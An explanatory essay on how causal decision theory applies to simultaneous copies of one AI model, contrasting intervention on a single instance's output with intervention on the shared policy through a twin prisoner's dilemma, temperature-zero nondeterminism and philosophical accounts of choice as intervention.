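# Intervening on One Instance's Output or on the Shared Policy: Causal Models of AI Model Copies

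## Two copies of one model as a causal graph

Under causal decision theory, a rational agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. Philosophers and computer scientists often work out those effects on a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. They suppose that an outside intervention sets the act, then calculate what changes as a result. When an AI model runs as several copies at once, it is ambiguous what the intervention should set. The copies share the parameters learned in training, so what one copy does is a good guide to what the others do, although no copy influences any other. Intervening on one copy's output leaves the others unchanged, while intervening on the policy, the mapping from inputs to outputs that all the copies run, changes them all together. In some situations, the two interventions lead to opposite choices.

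MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) note in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves, whereas other agents can duplicate an AI system's source code or weights.

### From prompt to output

A large language model computes its output from its *weights* and a *prompt*. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The prompt is the text the model receives for a given run, such as instructions, a document, or the conversation so far. An *instance*, or copy, is one run of the model on one prompt, and two instances of a model use the same weights. The *policy* is the mapping those weights implement from every possible prompt to an output or to probabilities over outputs.

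The output appears piece by piece. The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the calculation gives every token on the list a score, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a small program, the decoder, picks one token. That token joins the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, give the probability of token i as

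p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's score and T is the *temperature*, a setting outside the weights. Their toy example is a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature lifts the first of these to 0.869, and doubling it brings the first down to 0.453.

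The decoder then samples. Picture a line from 0 to 1, cut into four stretches whose lengths are the four probabilities. The computer draws a number between 0 and 1, and the token whose stretch contains that number goes into the text. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces the same series whenever it starts from the same state. So, as Hydari and Iqbal stress, anyone who fixes the weights, the text, the decoder, the state of the generator and the numerical details of the hardware has fixed the output as well. One can therefore write the output of a run as a function:

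A = f(W, X, N)

Here W is the weights, X is the prompt, and N is the sampling noise, meaning all the random numbers the run uses. The function f includes the model's calculation and the decoder's settings. When the run ends in a choice, f also includes the step that extracts the choice from the text. For a choice between cooperating and defecting, A is therefore either C or D.

### Seeing and setting

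An equation of this sort is a *structural equation*, which gives the variable on the left in terms of its direct causes on the right. Causation goes only from right to left, and Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, shows this by writing ":=" instead of "=". A *causal graph* represents these equations with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation has it on the right.

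Low air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop and also brings storms. The causal graph has an arrow from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm, but none between needle and storm. Pressure is a *common cause* of the other two, which makes them go together although neither influences the other. Statisticians call this pattern confounding.

Suppose the pressure is low on 20% of days. The barometer needle reads low on 95% of those days and on 5% of the others. A storm comes on 70% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others, so 22% of all days have storms. Someone who sees the needle read low should put the chance of a storm at about 60%. This is *conditioning*, written P(storm | needle = low). It means taking only the days on which the needle reads low and finding the fraction that have storms.

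Now someone pushes the needle down with a finger. The reading is low, but the chance of a storm is still 22%. This is an *intervention*, written do(needle = low) in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. We compute its effect by deleting the equation for the needle and substituting the fixed value wherever the needle appears in the other equations, which otherwise stay the same. Before the intervention, the joint probability was P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure). The intervention removes the middle factor. The needle's position no longer depends on the pressure, so it carries no information about it. An intervention can change only the variables downstream of it. Sjölander also describes consistency, the property that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves every other variable unchanged.

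### The graph of two copies

Two instances of one model that receive the same prompt obey

A1 = f(W, X, N1)

A2 = f(W, X, N2)

Both lines have the same function, weights and prompt, and differ only in the noise. N1 and N2 are independent because each run draws its own random numbers. In the graph, the weights and the prompt each have an arrow to both outputs, and each noise term has an arrow to its own output. No arrow joins A1 and A2. If a payoff U depends on what both copies do, A1 and A2 each have an arrow to U.

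This graph has the same structure as the barometer example, with the weights in place of air pressure as the common cause. MacDermott and colleagues draw a similar graph for two identical programs, with the source code as the common cause. The prompt is also a common cause, but both copies are given it, so there is nothing left to find out about it. The weights do leave something to find out, because an instance has no table of its own policy to consult, and usually nobody else does either.

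The copies' outputs are correlated because an observer is uncertain about the weights they share. Suppose the observer thinks training was equally likely to produce weights that make the model cooperate on this prompt 90% of the time and weights that make it cooperate 10% of the time. Before any run, the observer gives each copy a 50% chance of cooperating. If copy 1 then cooperates, that is evidence for the more cooperative weights. The observer's probability that copy 2 will cooperate rises to (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²) / 0.5 = 82%, even though copy 1's output has no effect on copy 2's.

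If the observer instead learns that the weights are the cooperative ones, they should expect copy 2 to cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever copy 1 did, because the remaining noise is independent. The actions of copies that sample are therefore correlated only for an observer who is unsure what the shared weights do.

The graph needs a node for the weights, W, as well as the two outputs, because a model of this kind requires independent error terms. Without W, the influence of the weights would have to go into the error terms N1 and N2, which would then no longer be independent. When two variables share a hidden influence, Sjölander gives that influence its own node.

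### Two ways to score an act

Causal decision theory (CDT) has an old rival, evidential decision theory (EDT). Under both, an agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, where utility U is a number for how good the outcome is by the agent's lights. They take the expectation differently:

EDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | A = a]

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(A = a)]

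An evidential decision theorist treats the act as an observation and asks which act would be the best news. A causal decision theorist treats it as an intervention and asks what it would cause. In both formulas, the agent also conditions on what it has observed, which for an instance is the prompt. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. Sjölander finds the literature vague on this point, and his versions of the formulas include the agent's subjective model as an explicit variable.

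The two quantities call for different data. MacDermott and colleagues explain that for the evidential one it is enough to watch similar agents face the same decision and record what they do and how they fare. The causal one needs an experiment in which an outsider assigns the acts at random. For model copies, the evidential data would be pairs of runs from many differently trained models, since pairs from a single model differ only through their independent noise. The causal experiment would mean overwriting one copy's answer before anyone counts the payoffs. (Whether an instance's own choice is anything like such an overwrite is a matter of dispute.)

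The case on which people try out these formulas is the *twin prisoner's dilemma*. Two copies of one agent see the same input, and each must cooperate or defect. Copy 1 gets:

| | Copy 2 cooperates | Copy 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1 cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Copy 1 defects** | 2 | 0 |

Copy 2's payoffs are the mirror image, and each copy cares only about its own. Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, yet two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. This is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma except for what the players know. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, you can see that your opponent has the same source code as you and that it compiles into the same policy for both, but you can find out what that policy does only by deciding. The causal and evidential formulas can give different answers in this game, and the causal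 answer depends on where in the graph you intervene.

### When the outputs really are identical

Two instances of one model may act differently, although thought experiments about twins tend to assume that both always do the same thing. If each copy cooperates with probability p and the noise is independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 98% when p is 0.99 and 58% when p is 0.7.

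*Deterministic copies* are instances without sampling noise, so the weights and prompt completely determine the output. They are usually obtained by setting the temperature to zero. The formula above is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, but as T shrinks, the probability concentrates on the token with the highest score. At temperature 0, software normally picks the top token every time, with a fixed rule for ties. This involves no random numbers, so both copies output f(W, X).

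Atil et al. (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight common tasks, at settings that should have been deterministic, and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% from run to run. Anthropic warns in its *Glossary* for Claude users that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why. The lab's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

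The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, and 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Other users' requests therefore slightly change the token scores. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one ranks first, and from then on the model is continuing two different texts. Thinking Machines Lab pointed out that a model's ordinary forward calculation does not depend on the order in which the chip's parallel processors finish, which had been a common explanation. When the researchers used routines that add in the same order at every batch size, all thousand completions were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller Qwen model, a batch of requests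 took 42 seconds instead of 26.

The slowdown from deterministic inference has since shrunk. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a different approach, LLM-42, which decodes, verifies and rolls back where necessary, so the slowdown is roughly limited to the requests that need determinism.

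Leftover numerical noise probably matters little for a choice between two acts if the model strongly favors one of them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of token probabilities across chips, batch sizes and models, found significant run-to-run variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible amount near 0 or 1. A model that is almost certain to defect on a prompt will therefore defect in nearly every batch, while a model that is close to undecided may choose differently from one batch to another. Such differences are more likely if the model reasons at length before it answers, because two runs can diverge at any token. In the equations, N also includes batch size.

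Many customers cannot set the temperature to zero. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, includes a similar error message, which gives 1 as the only accepted value. The outputs of two instances of such a model, each with its own random numbers, are correlated but not identical.

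An operator who runs the model on their own machines can also get identical outputs from two instances while sampling above temperature zero. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed, the starting state for the random numbers, with each request. If two instances get the same prompt and seed, N1 equals N2 and their outputs match token for token. The seed is then a second common cause, alongside the weights.

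## Two places to intervene, worked on one example

Before anyone can intervene on the policy, the graph of two copies needs a node for it. Call the policy Π and put it between the weights and the outputs. The weights determine Π, and Π determines each output, together with the prompt and the noise. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, only one part of the policy matters: the rule Π(x) at the prompt x that both copies receive. Let Π(x) be the probability of cooperating on that prompt, and let a single random number between 0 and 1 settle each copy's answer. The equations are then

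Π := the mapping that W implements

A1 := cooperate if N1 < Π(x), otherwise defect

A2 := cooperate if N2 < Π(x), otherwise defect

U1 := 2·A2 − A1

The last line counts cooperating as 1 and defecting as 0, and it reproduces copy 1's payoffs in the earlier table. A copy that cooperates loses one point and gives the other copy two. The copies are deterministic when Π(x) is exactly 0 or 1, because the noise then makes no difference.

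### Setting one copy's output

The *instance-level intervention*, do(A1 = a), deletes the equation for A1 and puts the fixed value a in its place. Another name for it is *local surgery*. The weights, the policy and the equation for A2 stay as they were. As with the barometer needle that someone pushes down, A1 no longer carries any information about its usual cause, here the policy. Copy 2 cooperates with the same probability as before, whatever value copy 1's output takes. If that probability is q, then

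E[U1 | do(A1 = C)] = 2q − 1

E[U1 | do(A1 = D)] = 2q

Defecting is worth one point more than cooperating for every q. The earlier observer, who gave equal chances to the 90% and the 10% weights, has q = 0.5, so cooperating is worth 0 and defecting 1. Finding out which weights the copies have would change both values but not the gap. With the 90% weights the values are 0.8 and 1.8, and with the 10% weights they are −0.8 and 0.2.

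### Setting the policy

The *policy-level intervention*, do(Π = π), replaces the equation for Π with a fixed policy. This cuts the arrow from the weights to the policy but leaves the equations for A1 and A2 unchanged, and both depend on Π. Suppose the copies are deterministic. If the new policy cooperates at x, both copies cooperate and copy 1 gets 1. If it defects at x, both defect and copy 1 gets 0. Cooperating therefore gives copy 1 one point more than defecting, whereas under local surgery it gives one point less.

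With sampling, a policy that cooperates with probability p makes each copy cooperate independently with that probability. At p = 0.9, both cooperate 81% of the time, copy 1 cooperates alone 9% of the time, and copy 1 defects alone 9% of the time. Copy 1's expected payoff is 0.81 − 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.9. For any p, the expected payoff is p, so the best policy is to cooperate every time.

Letting the two probabilities differ shows how the verdicts come apart. If copy 1 cooperates with probability p1 and copy 2 with probability p2, copy 1 expects

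E[U1] = 2p2 − p1

Raising p1 alone costs copy 1 one point per unit of probability, and raising p2 alone earns it two. Raising both together earns it one. Take two copies that cooperate half the time. Changing copy 1 alone from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers its expected payoff by 0.1, while changing the shared policy from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it by 0.1. (The same two slopes matter when copies learn from these payoffs, because an update to shared weights moves p1 and p2 together.)

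Changing p1 alone gives copy 1 a new probability of cooperating, while do(A1 = a) fixes its act. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) call the first a *soft* intervention, and call interventions that fix a value *hard*.

### Decision rules as nodes

Causal models of games already include nodes like Π. Hammond and colleagues use *mechanised graphs*, in which every ordinary variable has one extra parent, its mechanism. The mechanism of a decision is its *decision rule*, which gives the probability of each act for each possible observation. The mechanism of any other variable holds the parameters of its distribution, such as how likely a worker is to be lazy. Arrows can also run between mechanisms, because players choose their rules based on the game's parameters and each other's rules.

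The running example has a worker who is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and who can go to university. Going to university loses a hard worker 1 point and a lazy one 2, and getting a job gains either of them 5. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. An automated system does the hiring, and its only input is whether the worker went to university.

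Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university after both sides have settled on their rules, and the hiring system does not know. Hammond and colleagues call this a *post-policy* intervention, and it acts on the decision itself. The hiring system keeps its old rule. The worker can expect 3.5 if that rule is to hire graduates, and −1.5 if it is to reject them. (Rejecting graduates can be part of an equilibrium if no worker ever goes to university, because then the system never has to apply the rule.)

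Now suppose that a lottery sends half of all workers to university, and that the firm knows this before it chooses a hiring rule. This is a *pre-policy* intervention on the worker's decision rule. A degree no longer indicates who works hard, so the firm does best to hire everyone. The worker's expected payoff is 4.25, which is 5 for the job minus an average of 0.75 for university.

Despite the names, Hammond and colleagues base the difference on what players know when they choose, not on the order of play. There can therefore be cases in between, where some players know about an intervention and others do not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to these cases. It builds every intervention from four basic operations: fixing an ordinary variable, fixing a mechanism, adding an ordinary variable and removing one.

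In the game between copies, do(A1 = a) is a post-policy intervention on an ordinary variable. The policy is already in place, and copy 2 runs it without knowing that anything has happened to copy 1. The intervention do(Π = π) fixes a mechanism, but it affects the other player differently from the lottery. The firm learns of the lottery and chooses a new hiring rule, whereas copy 2 doesn't know about the intervention or choose a response to it. Copy 2 cooperates only because the policy it runs now prescribes cooperation.

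In a prisoner's dilemma between strangers, each player has a separate decision rule. If we fix player 1's rule to "cooperate" and announce it, player 2's best response is to defect, because defecting scores one point more against any opponent. Player 1 then gets −1, compared with 0 if we fix its rule to "defect". So intervening on the rule instead of the act makes cooperation the better choice only if the two players run the same rule, or one player's rule depends on the other's in some other way.

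MacDermott and colleagues draw two causal graphs of the twin prisoner's dilemma. In one, each twin has its own policy node and the source code is a common cause of both policies, so setting one twin's policy does not change the other's. In the other graph, the second twin's policy is downstream of the first's, so setting the first changes both. The single node Π used here behaves like the second graph. Whether that is the right model depends on what Π represents, which can't be determined from the arithmetic.

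### One formula, two nodes

Both computations use the formula of causal decision theory,

E[U1 | do(V = v)]

with A1 as the variable V in one case and Π in the other. The graph, the payoffs, the procedure and the agent's beliefs about the weights are the same throughout. Two people could agree on all of this, and agree that an agent should pick the option with the best causal effects, yet give opposite advice because they disagree about what the option is.

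An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) usually treats the act, here A1, as what it chooses, and defects. Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever that function runs. MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as a version of CDT that intervenes on the decision rule and counts the twin's policy as a consequence of the agent's own.

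At the policy node, learning that the policy cooperates at x also gives the same expected payoff as making it cooperate at x. The weights influence the payoff only through Π, so no common cause connects the policy and the payoff by another route. Evidential and causal decision theorists would therefore agree in this game if both scored policies, and they disagree only about A1.

### Is a decision an intervention?

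Suppose an evidential decision theorist scores copy 1's act in the game with sampling, again with equal chances for the 90% and the 10% weights. If copy 1 cooperates, copy 2 does so with probability 0.82, as worked out earlier. By symmetry, if copy 1 defects, copy 2 cooperates with probability 0.18. The expected payoffs are 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64 for cooperating and 2 × 0.18 = 0.36 for defecting. The same beliefs now give three pairs of numbers:

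| What copy 1 supposes | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that A1 = a | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Someone sets A1 = a | 0 | 1 |
| Someone sets the rule Π(x) to always do a | 1 | 0 |

Conditioning on the act and intervening on the policy both favor cooperation here, but for different reasons, and in other cases they recommend different acts. Evidential reasoning favors cooperation only if copy 2's probability of cooperating is more than 0.5 higher when copy 1 cooperates than when it defects. Suppose the two possible kinds of weights cooperate 70% and 30% of the time. Copy 2 then cooperates with probability 0.58 if copy 1 cooperates and 0.42 if it defects, so an evidential decision theorist defects, for an expected payoff of 0.84 rather than 0.16. Intervening on the policy still favors cooperation by one point.

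Clark Glymour and Christopher Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that conditioning and intervening need not be rival principles of choice. Evidential and causal decision theorists can both use expected utility conditional on an event, and disagree only about whether that event is the act, here A1, or an action to bring the act about. Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, quotes them as saying that the difference "does not turn on any difference in normative principles". The disagreement is about causal processes, since causal decision theorists think that an intervention occurs when somebody decides and evidential decision theorists think that it does not.

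The graph can represent this with a variable I that has an arrow into A1 and no incoming arrows. When I is "none", A1 follows the policy as usual. When I is "cooperate" or "defect", A1 takes that value regardless of the policy. Conditioning on I = cooperate gives copy 1 no information about copy 2, because the path from I to A2 through the policy has two arrows meeting head to head at A1. The variables at the ends of such a path are independent unless we learn about the variable where the arrows meet or something downstream of it. In this example, conditioning on I gives 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, the same as do(A1 = a).

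The dispute then becomes a factual question about whether an instance's output stops depending on the weights when the instance decides. The answer is not obvious even for ordinary decision makers. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, start from models that only map actions to probabilities of outcomes, and ask what further assumptions would justify treating an action as a structural intervention. Stern argues that an agent should think of its choice as an intervention in some decisions, think that it cannot intervene in others, and be unsure in still others.

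### What conditioning on an intervention misses

Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, took up Glymour and Meek's proposal and applied causal graphs to "exotic" situations, such as those with crystal balls or time travelers, where the agent has evidence about the results of its own choice. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, uses a simpler case to explain why such evidence causes trouble. Fiona eats lunch and dinner at different restaurants and has food poisoning the next day. Normally, learning whether lunch was contaminated gives no evidence about dinner. Once she is ill, though, learning that lunch was fine makes it likely that dinner was contaminated.

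The copies can run into the same problem. Suppose a reliable crystal ball shows copy 1 that the two outputs will match. Whether they match is a common effect of A1 and A2, as Fiona's illness is a common effect of two meals. Given this evidence, intervening to cooperate implies that copy 2 cooperates too, and intervening to defect implies that it defects. Conditioning on interventions now scores cooperation at 1 and defection at 0, although copy 1 still does not influence copy 2. Knowing that the copies have the same weights is different, because that is knowledge about causes of the outputs rather than an effect of them. Versions of causal decision theory disagree about exotic choices, and Stern thinks that interventionists need a new way of updating on such evidence.

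Hitchcock also defended a more general view, which Stern reports under the name "causal decision metatheory". It holds that anyone facing a decision problem should use a causal model to state both the causal structure they assume and the question they are asking. This advice suits the two copies because people who accept the same structure can still ask about intervening on A1 or on Π.

Glymour and Meek's version has a second weakness, which arises even without a crystal ball. Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* demonstrates it with an agent who is sure that its choice is an intervention but unsure which of two causal models is true. Applied to the copies, the first model gives copy 1 a probability of 0.9 of intervening to cooperate, and copy 2 a probability of 0.9 of cooperating. In the second model, both probabilities are 0.1. The two events are independent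 in each model. But if copy 1 finds the models equally likely, its own intervention to cooperate is evidence for the first model, so it should raise its probability that copy 2 cooperates from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The expected payoffs are again 0.64 for cooperating and 0.36 for defecting, so copy 1 cooperates because of a correlation that it knows is not causal.

The operator do(A1 = a) avoids this problem because it does not change the probabilities of the two models. A probability given do(A1 = a) is not a conditional probability, although it is written with the same vertical bar. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls the notation misleading for that reason, and reads it as the probability of an effect when the act is *made* to happen. The equivalent repair to Glymour and Meek's formula is to calculate the expected payoffs within each model, then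 average them using the agent's prior beliefs. Schwarz credits this repair to Stern and points out that it removes the need for interventions. That holds for copies that sample, because their outputs are independent once the weights are given. Within each model, copy 1 therefore gets the same result whether it conditions on its act or intervenes on it, and defecting wins by one point.

An evidential decision theorist can also arrive at defection if it knows more. Vassend describes sophisticated versions of evidential decision theory that, in effect, condition on whatever confounds the act and the outcome, which for copy 1 is the shared policy. If copy 1 knew that the policy cooperated with probability p, its own act would give it no further evidence about copy 2. It would expect 2p − 1 from cooperating and 2p from defecting, so it would defect. The evidential case for cooperation in the sampled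 game therefore depends on copy 1 not knowing its own policy. The policy-level intervention supports cooperation even if copy 1 knows its policy, because the intervention replaces that policy.

In a later paper, *The Chances of Choices*, the philosopher Reuben Stern tries to save the original formula by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. He proposes that just before an agent settles a genuine choice, the chances must not favor any option over the others. An intervention to cooperate would then be equally likely in both of Schwarz's models and would be no evidence for either. This condition is demanding for a language model, whose weights and prompt fix the chance of every output. An instance that cooperates with probability 0.9 would not be making a genuine choice in Stern's sense. Deterministic copies are even further from meeting the condition, and Schwarz objects that when prior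 causes fully determine an act, there may be no intervention variable for the agent to condition on.

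## Does local surgery make sense for deterministic copies?

Local surgery changes copy 1's output and leaves the weights and copy 2 alone. When the copies are deterministic and the hardware works, no ordinary run turns out this way, because the weights and the prompt fix both outputs. The formula for do(A1 = a) still has a value, and people can bring about the change it describes, so the intervention is coherent in those two senses. It is much harder to settle whether that change has anything to do with what copy 1 does when it chooses.

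### The formula has a value

If the copies are deterministic and their weights make them cooperate on the prompt, then P(A1 = D) is zero. The conditional expectation E[U1 | A1 = D] is therefore undefined, because there are no runs to average over. Intervening to set A1 = D is still well defined, because it only replaces the equation for A1. Under this intervention, copy 2 still cooperates and copy 1 gets a payoff of 2.

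Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, describes this step in terms of possible worlds. A world is any combination of values for the variables, and a "legal" world is one that satisfies all the equations. If the weights are equally likely to be ones that always cooperate on the prompt or ones that always defect, there are two legal worlds, one in which both copies cooperate and one in which both defect, each with probability 0.5. The intervention do(A1 = D) leaves the probability of joint defection at 0.5 and moves the other 0.5 to a world in which the weights are still the cooperating ones and copy 2 still cooperates, but copy 1 defects. That world violates the old equations but satisfies the new ones. Copy 1 therefore expects a payoff of 1 from defecting and, by the same procedure, 0 from cooperating, as in the game with sampling.

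These numbers have to come from the equations of the full causal model. A record of a million deterministic pairs would contain no lone defectors, so it couldn't be used to estimate what a lone defector gets. Huber notes in *Intervening is Conditioning* that the usual method of calculating an intervention's effects from observed conditional probabilities fails when the intervention creates combinations of values that never occur.

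Huber also argues that intervening is a kind of conditioning, in which the agent conditions on the information that A1 = D *has been made* true, which is stronger than the information that it is true. One version of CDT then becomes a form of EDT for agents who condition on everything they know. According to Huber, this often includes the fact that the agent brings about the act all by itself. Whether that holds for copy 1 is in dispute, since copy 1 may know that its output will be D without knowing that anything has replaced the equation that normally produces its output.

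### People can carry it out

An engineer could overwrite copy 1's stored answer before anyone counts the payoffs, and a faulty memory cell could do the same by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists the philosopher James Woodward's four conditions for such an event to count as an intervention. The table applies them to an event that changes copy 1's output, with copy 2's output as the possible effect.

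| Condition | Event that fails it |
|---|---|
| The event alone settles copy 1's output | A fault that inverts whatever answer the run produces, so that the output still depends on the weights |
| The event does not affect copy 2 except through copy 1's output | A fault in stored weights that both copies read |
| No cause of the event affects copy 2 by another route | A monitor with the same weights as the copies decides whether to overwrite the answer |
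| The event leaves copy 2's other causes unchanged | An edit to the prompt file that both copies receive |

If an engineer tosses a coin and overwrites copy 1's answer with the result, that intervention meets all four conditions. Corrupting the stored weights is also an intervention, but it acts on the weights and changes what both copies do.

Woodward's definition of an intervention does not mention people, so a stuck memory cell can qualify. The change need not even be physically possible, though overwriting a file is. Perhaps no physical process could alter the moon's pull on the tides without also affecting the tides in some other way, but we can still calculate the result of such a change from Newton's theory, and for Woodward that is enough.

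An act can be free without being an intervention. An experimenter might check the air pressure and then freely set a barometer's needle to match it. The needle would still be a good guide to storms, because the experimenter's choice depends on the pressure. So even if copy 1 chooses freely, in any sense, its choice need not cut its output off from the weights.

### Is the instance's own choice an intervention?

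The case against treating copy 1's choice as local surgery has four premises:

1. The weights and the prompt fix each copy's output.
2. Both copies have the same weights and the same prompt.
3. Nothing copy 1 does in its run changes the weights or the prompt.
4. An agent should consider only those outcomes of an act that are compatible with the facts its act cannot change.

The first two premises imply that the copies' outputs always match. The other two then imply that copy 1 should ignore the 2 points for defecting alone and the −1 for cooperating alone. That leaves 1 point for joint cooperation and 0 for joint defection for it to compare.

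The first premise is an idealization, since rounding can make runs differ even at temperature zero, but the right software comes close to satisfying it. The second is part of the example. The third holds for any ordinary run, because such a run starts after training has ended and the prompt has arrived. A defender of CDT will therefore dispute the fourth.

The argument may also prove too much. If the weights produce cooperation, the facts outside copy 1's control rule out a mismatch, but they also rule out defection by copy 1. The argument would then leave copy 1 with only one option and nothing to decide. Anyone who accepts the fourth premise has to explain how an agent can evaluate an act that may be impossible. Copy 1's uncertainty about which act is impossible helps with this explanation.

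Schwarz gives a different argument against the idea that choices are interventions. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a second box containing $1,000. Schwarz considers a version in which earlier causes completely determine your choice, and the predictor sometimes errs only because it cannot see all of them. Your choice then has no error term, meaning no independent influence that could separate it from its usual causes, so nothing in the model could count as your intervening. Schwarz doesn't conclude that you have no choice. He points out that robots face decisions even though almost nobody thinks they can escape their causes.

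Pearl remarked that if a model includes the whole universe, "interventions disappear", because nothing remains outside to intervene. Deterministic copies raise the same problem, because the equation A1 := f(W, X) has no noise term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls Pearl's claim controversial, because one can still imagine setting the universe to a different state and calculating what follows. The same reasoning justifies do(A1 = a), but it doesn't make copy 1 the one that sets A1.

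### Noise that does the intervening

Schwarz's second problem arises when there is noise, such as random electromagnetic fluctuations in your muscles that sometimes make you take one box or two. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, because they separate your act from its usual cause. But your beliefs and desires have no influence on them. If you evaluated taking one box by supposing that a fluctuation made you do it, you would be evaluating an involuntary movement rather than a choice.

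The random numbers in a sampled model are like these fluctuations. Suppose a random number between 0 and 1 determines whether the copy cooperates, and we compare the weights that cooperate 90% of the time with the weights that cooperate 10% of the time. If the number is below 0.1, the copy cooperates whichever weights it has, and if the number is above 0.9, it defects whichever weights it has. Between 0.1 and 0.9, its choice depends on the weights. In a fifth of runs, therefore, the random number overrides the difference between the weights, as an intervention would. Copy 1 does not control when this happens, and the number does not depend on its goals or reasons.

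The comparison with a twitch fits less well when the model reasons at length before it answers. Suppose the model, early in its reasoning, has a 60% chance of writing a word that leads it to think about the weights it shares with copy 2, and a 40% chance of writing one that leads it to the payoff table. The first train of thought nearly always ends in cooperation and the second in defection. The final answer then follows from the reasons the model has written down, so there is a good case for calling it the instance's own choice. But the random draw that picked the word came before those reasons, and no reason favored its outcome. After that draw, the weights and the text so far almost completely determine the answer, so by the time the instance chooses, hardly any noise is left that could serve as an intervention.

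Copy 2 draws its own random numbers, so in this example the copies agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Mismatches often happen without surgery, so the first premise of the case against local surgery fails. As before, a copy that knows these probabilities should defect, and CDT can reach this conclusion without interventions by comparing the acts within each hypothesis about the weights.

The same method fails for deterministic copies. On the hypothesis that the weights cooperate, defecting has probability zero, so its expected payoff is undefined. *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* treats this as a general difficulty for causal decision theory (CDT), with three ways out: to assume, against the evidence, that nothing predetermines one's choices; to give up the reasoning that favors taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem; or to count outcomes one knows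 to be impossible. Local surgery on deterministic copies does the third, since it counts a lone defection that copy 1 is certain will not occur.

### Miracles and slightly different pasts

A defender of CDT can reply that deliberation always involves supposing things that will not happen. To decide whether to defect, copy 1 considers what would happen if it did. But if determinism is true, acting differently would require either a different past or a break in the laws of nature, so we have to choose which of the two to suppose.

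In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) holds that if you had acted differently, history would have been the same until shortly before the act. Then a small "miracle", a local violation of the actual laws, would have led to the different act, and everything afterwards would have followed the actual laws.

Suppose the shared weights make both copies cooperate, and consider what would have happened if copy 1 had defected. A small miracle in copy 1's chip, just before its answer, is enough to make it defect. Copy 2 runs on a different chip, which is unaffected, so copy 2 still cooperates. Changing both copies would take either a second miracle or an earlier one in the stored weights, and both are larger departures from what actually happened. Lewis's account therefore gives the same answer as local surgery. To apply it, though, we have to know that copy 1's calculation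 affects only copy 1 while the stored weights affect both. Woodward (2023), in *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability*, makes the general point that it is unclear where to put the miracles without causal information of this kind.

In *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016), Cian Dorr defends the rival view that if you had acted differently, the laws would still have held and history would have been different all the way back, though typically only *very slightly* until shortly before the act. Although both copies' outputs follow from a shared past, a tiny difference long ago could lead to a stray particle flipping a bit in copy 1's chip without changing copy 2's output. A past in which training produced defecting weights would change both outputs, but it would differ visibly from the actual past for as long as those weights have existed. So if we hold only the laws of physics fixed,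 copy 2 cooperates on Dorr's view too.

The answer reverses if we also hold fixed that copy 1's chip runs the program correctly. Copy 1 can then defect only if the weights or the prompt are different, and copy 2 shares both. There is a good reason to hold this fixed. When we ask what would happen if copy 1 *chose* to defect, we are not asking about a malfunction. (It would be impossible for the same weights and prompt to give a different answer with no malfunction at all, so supposing that they did raises separate problems.)

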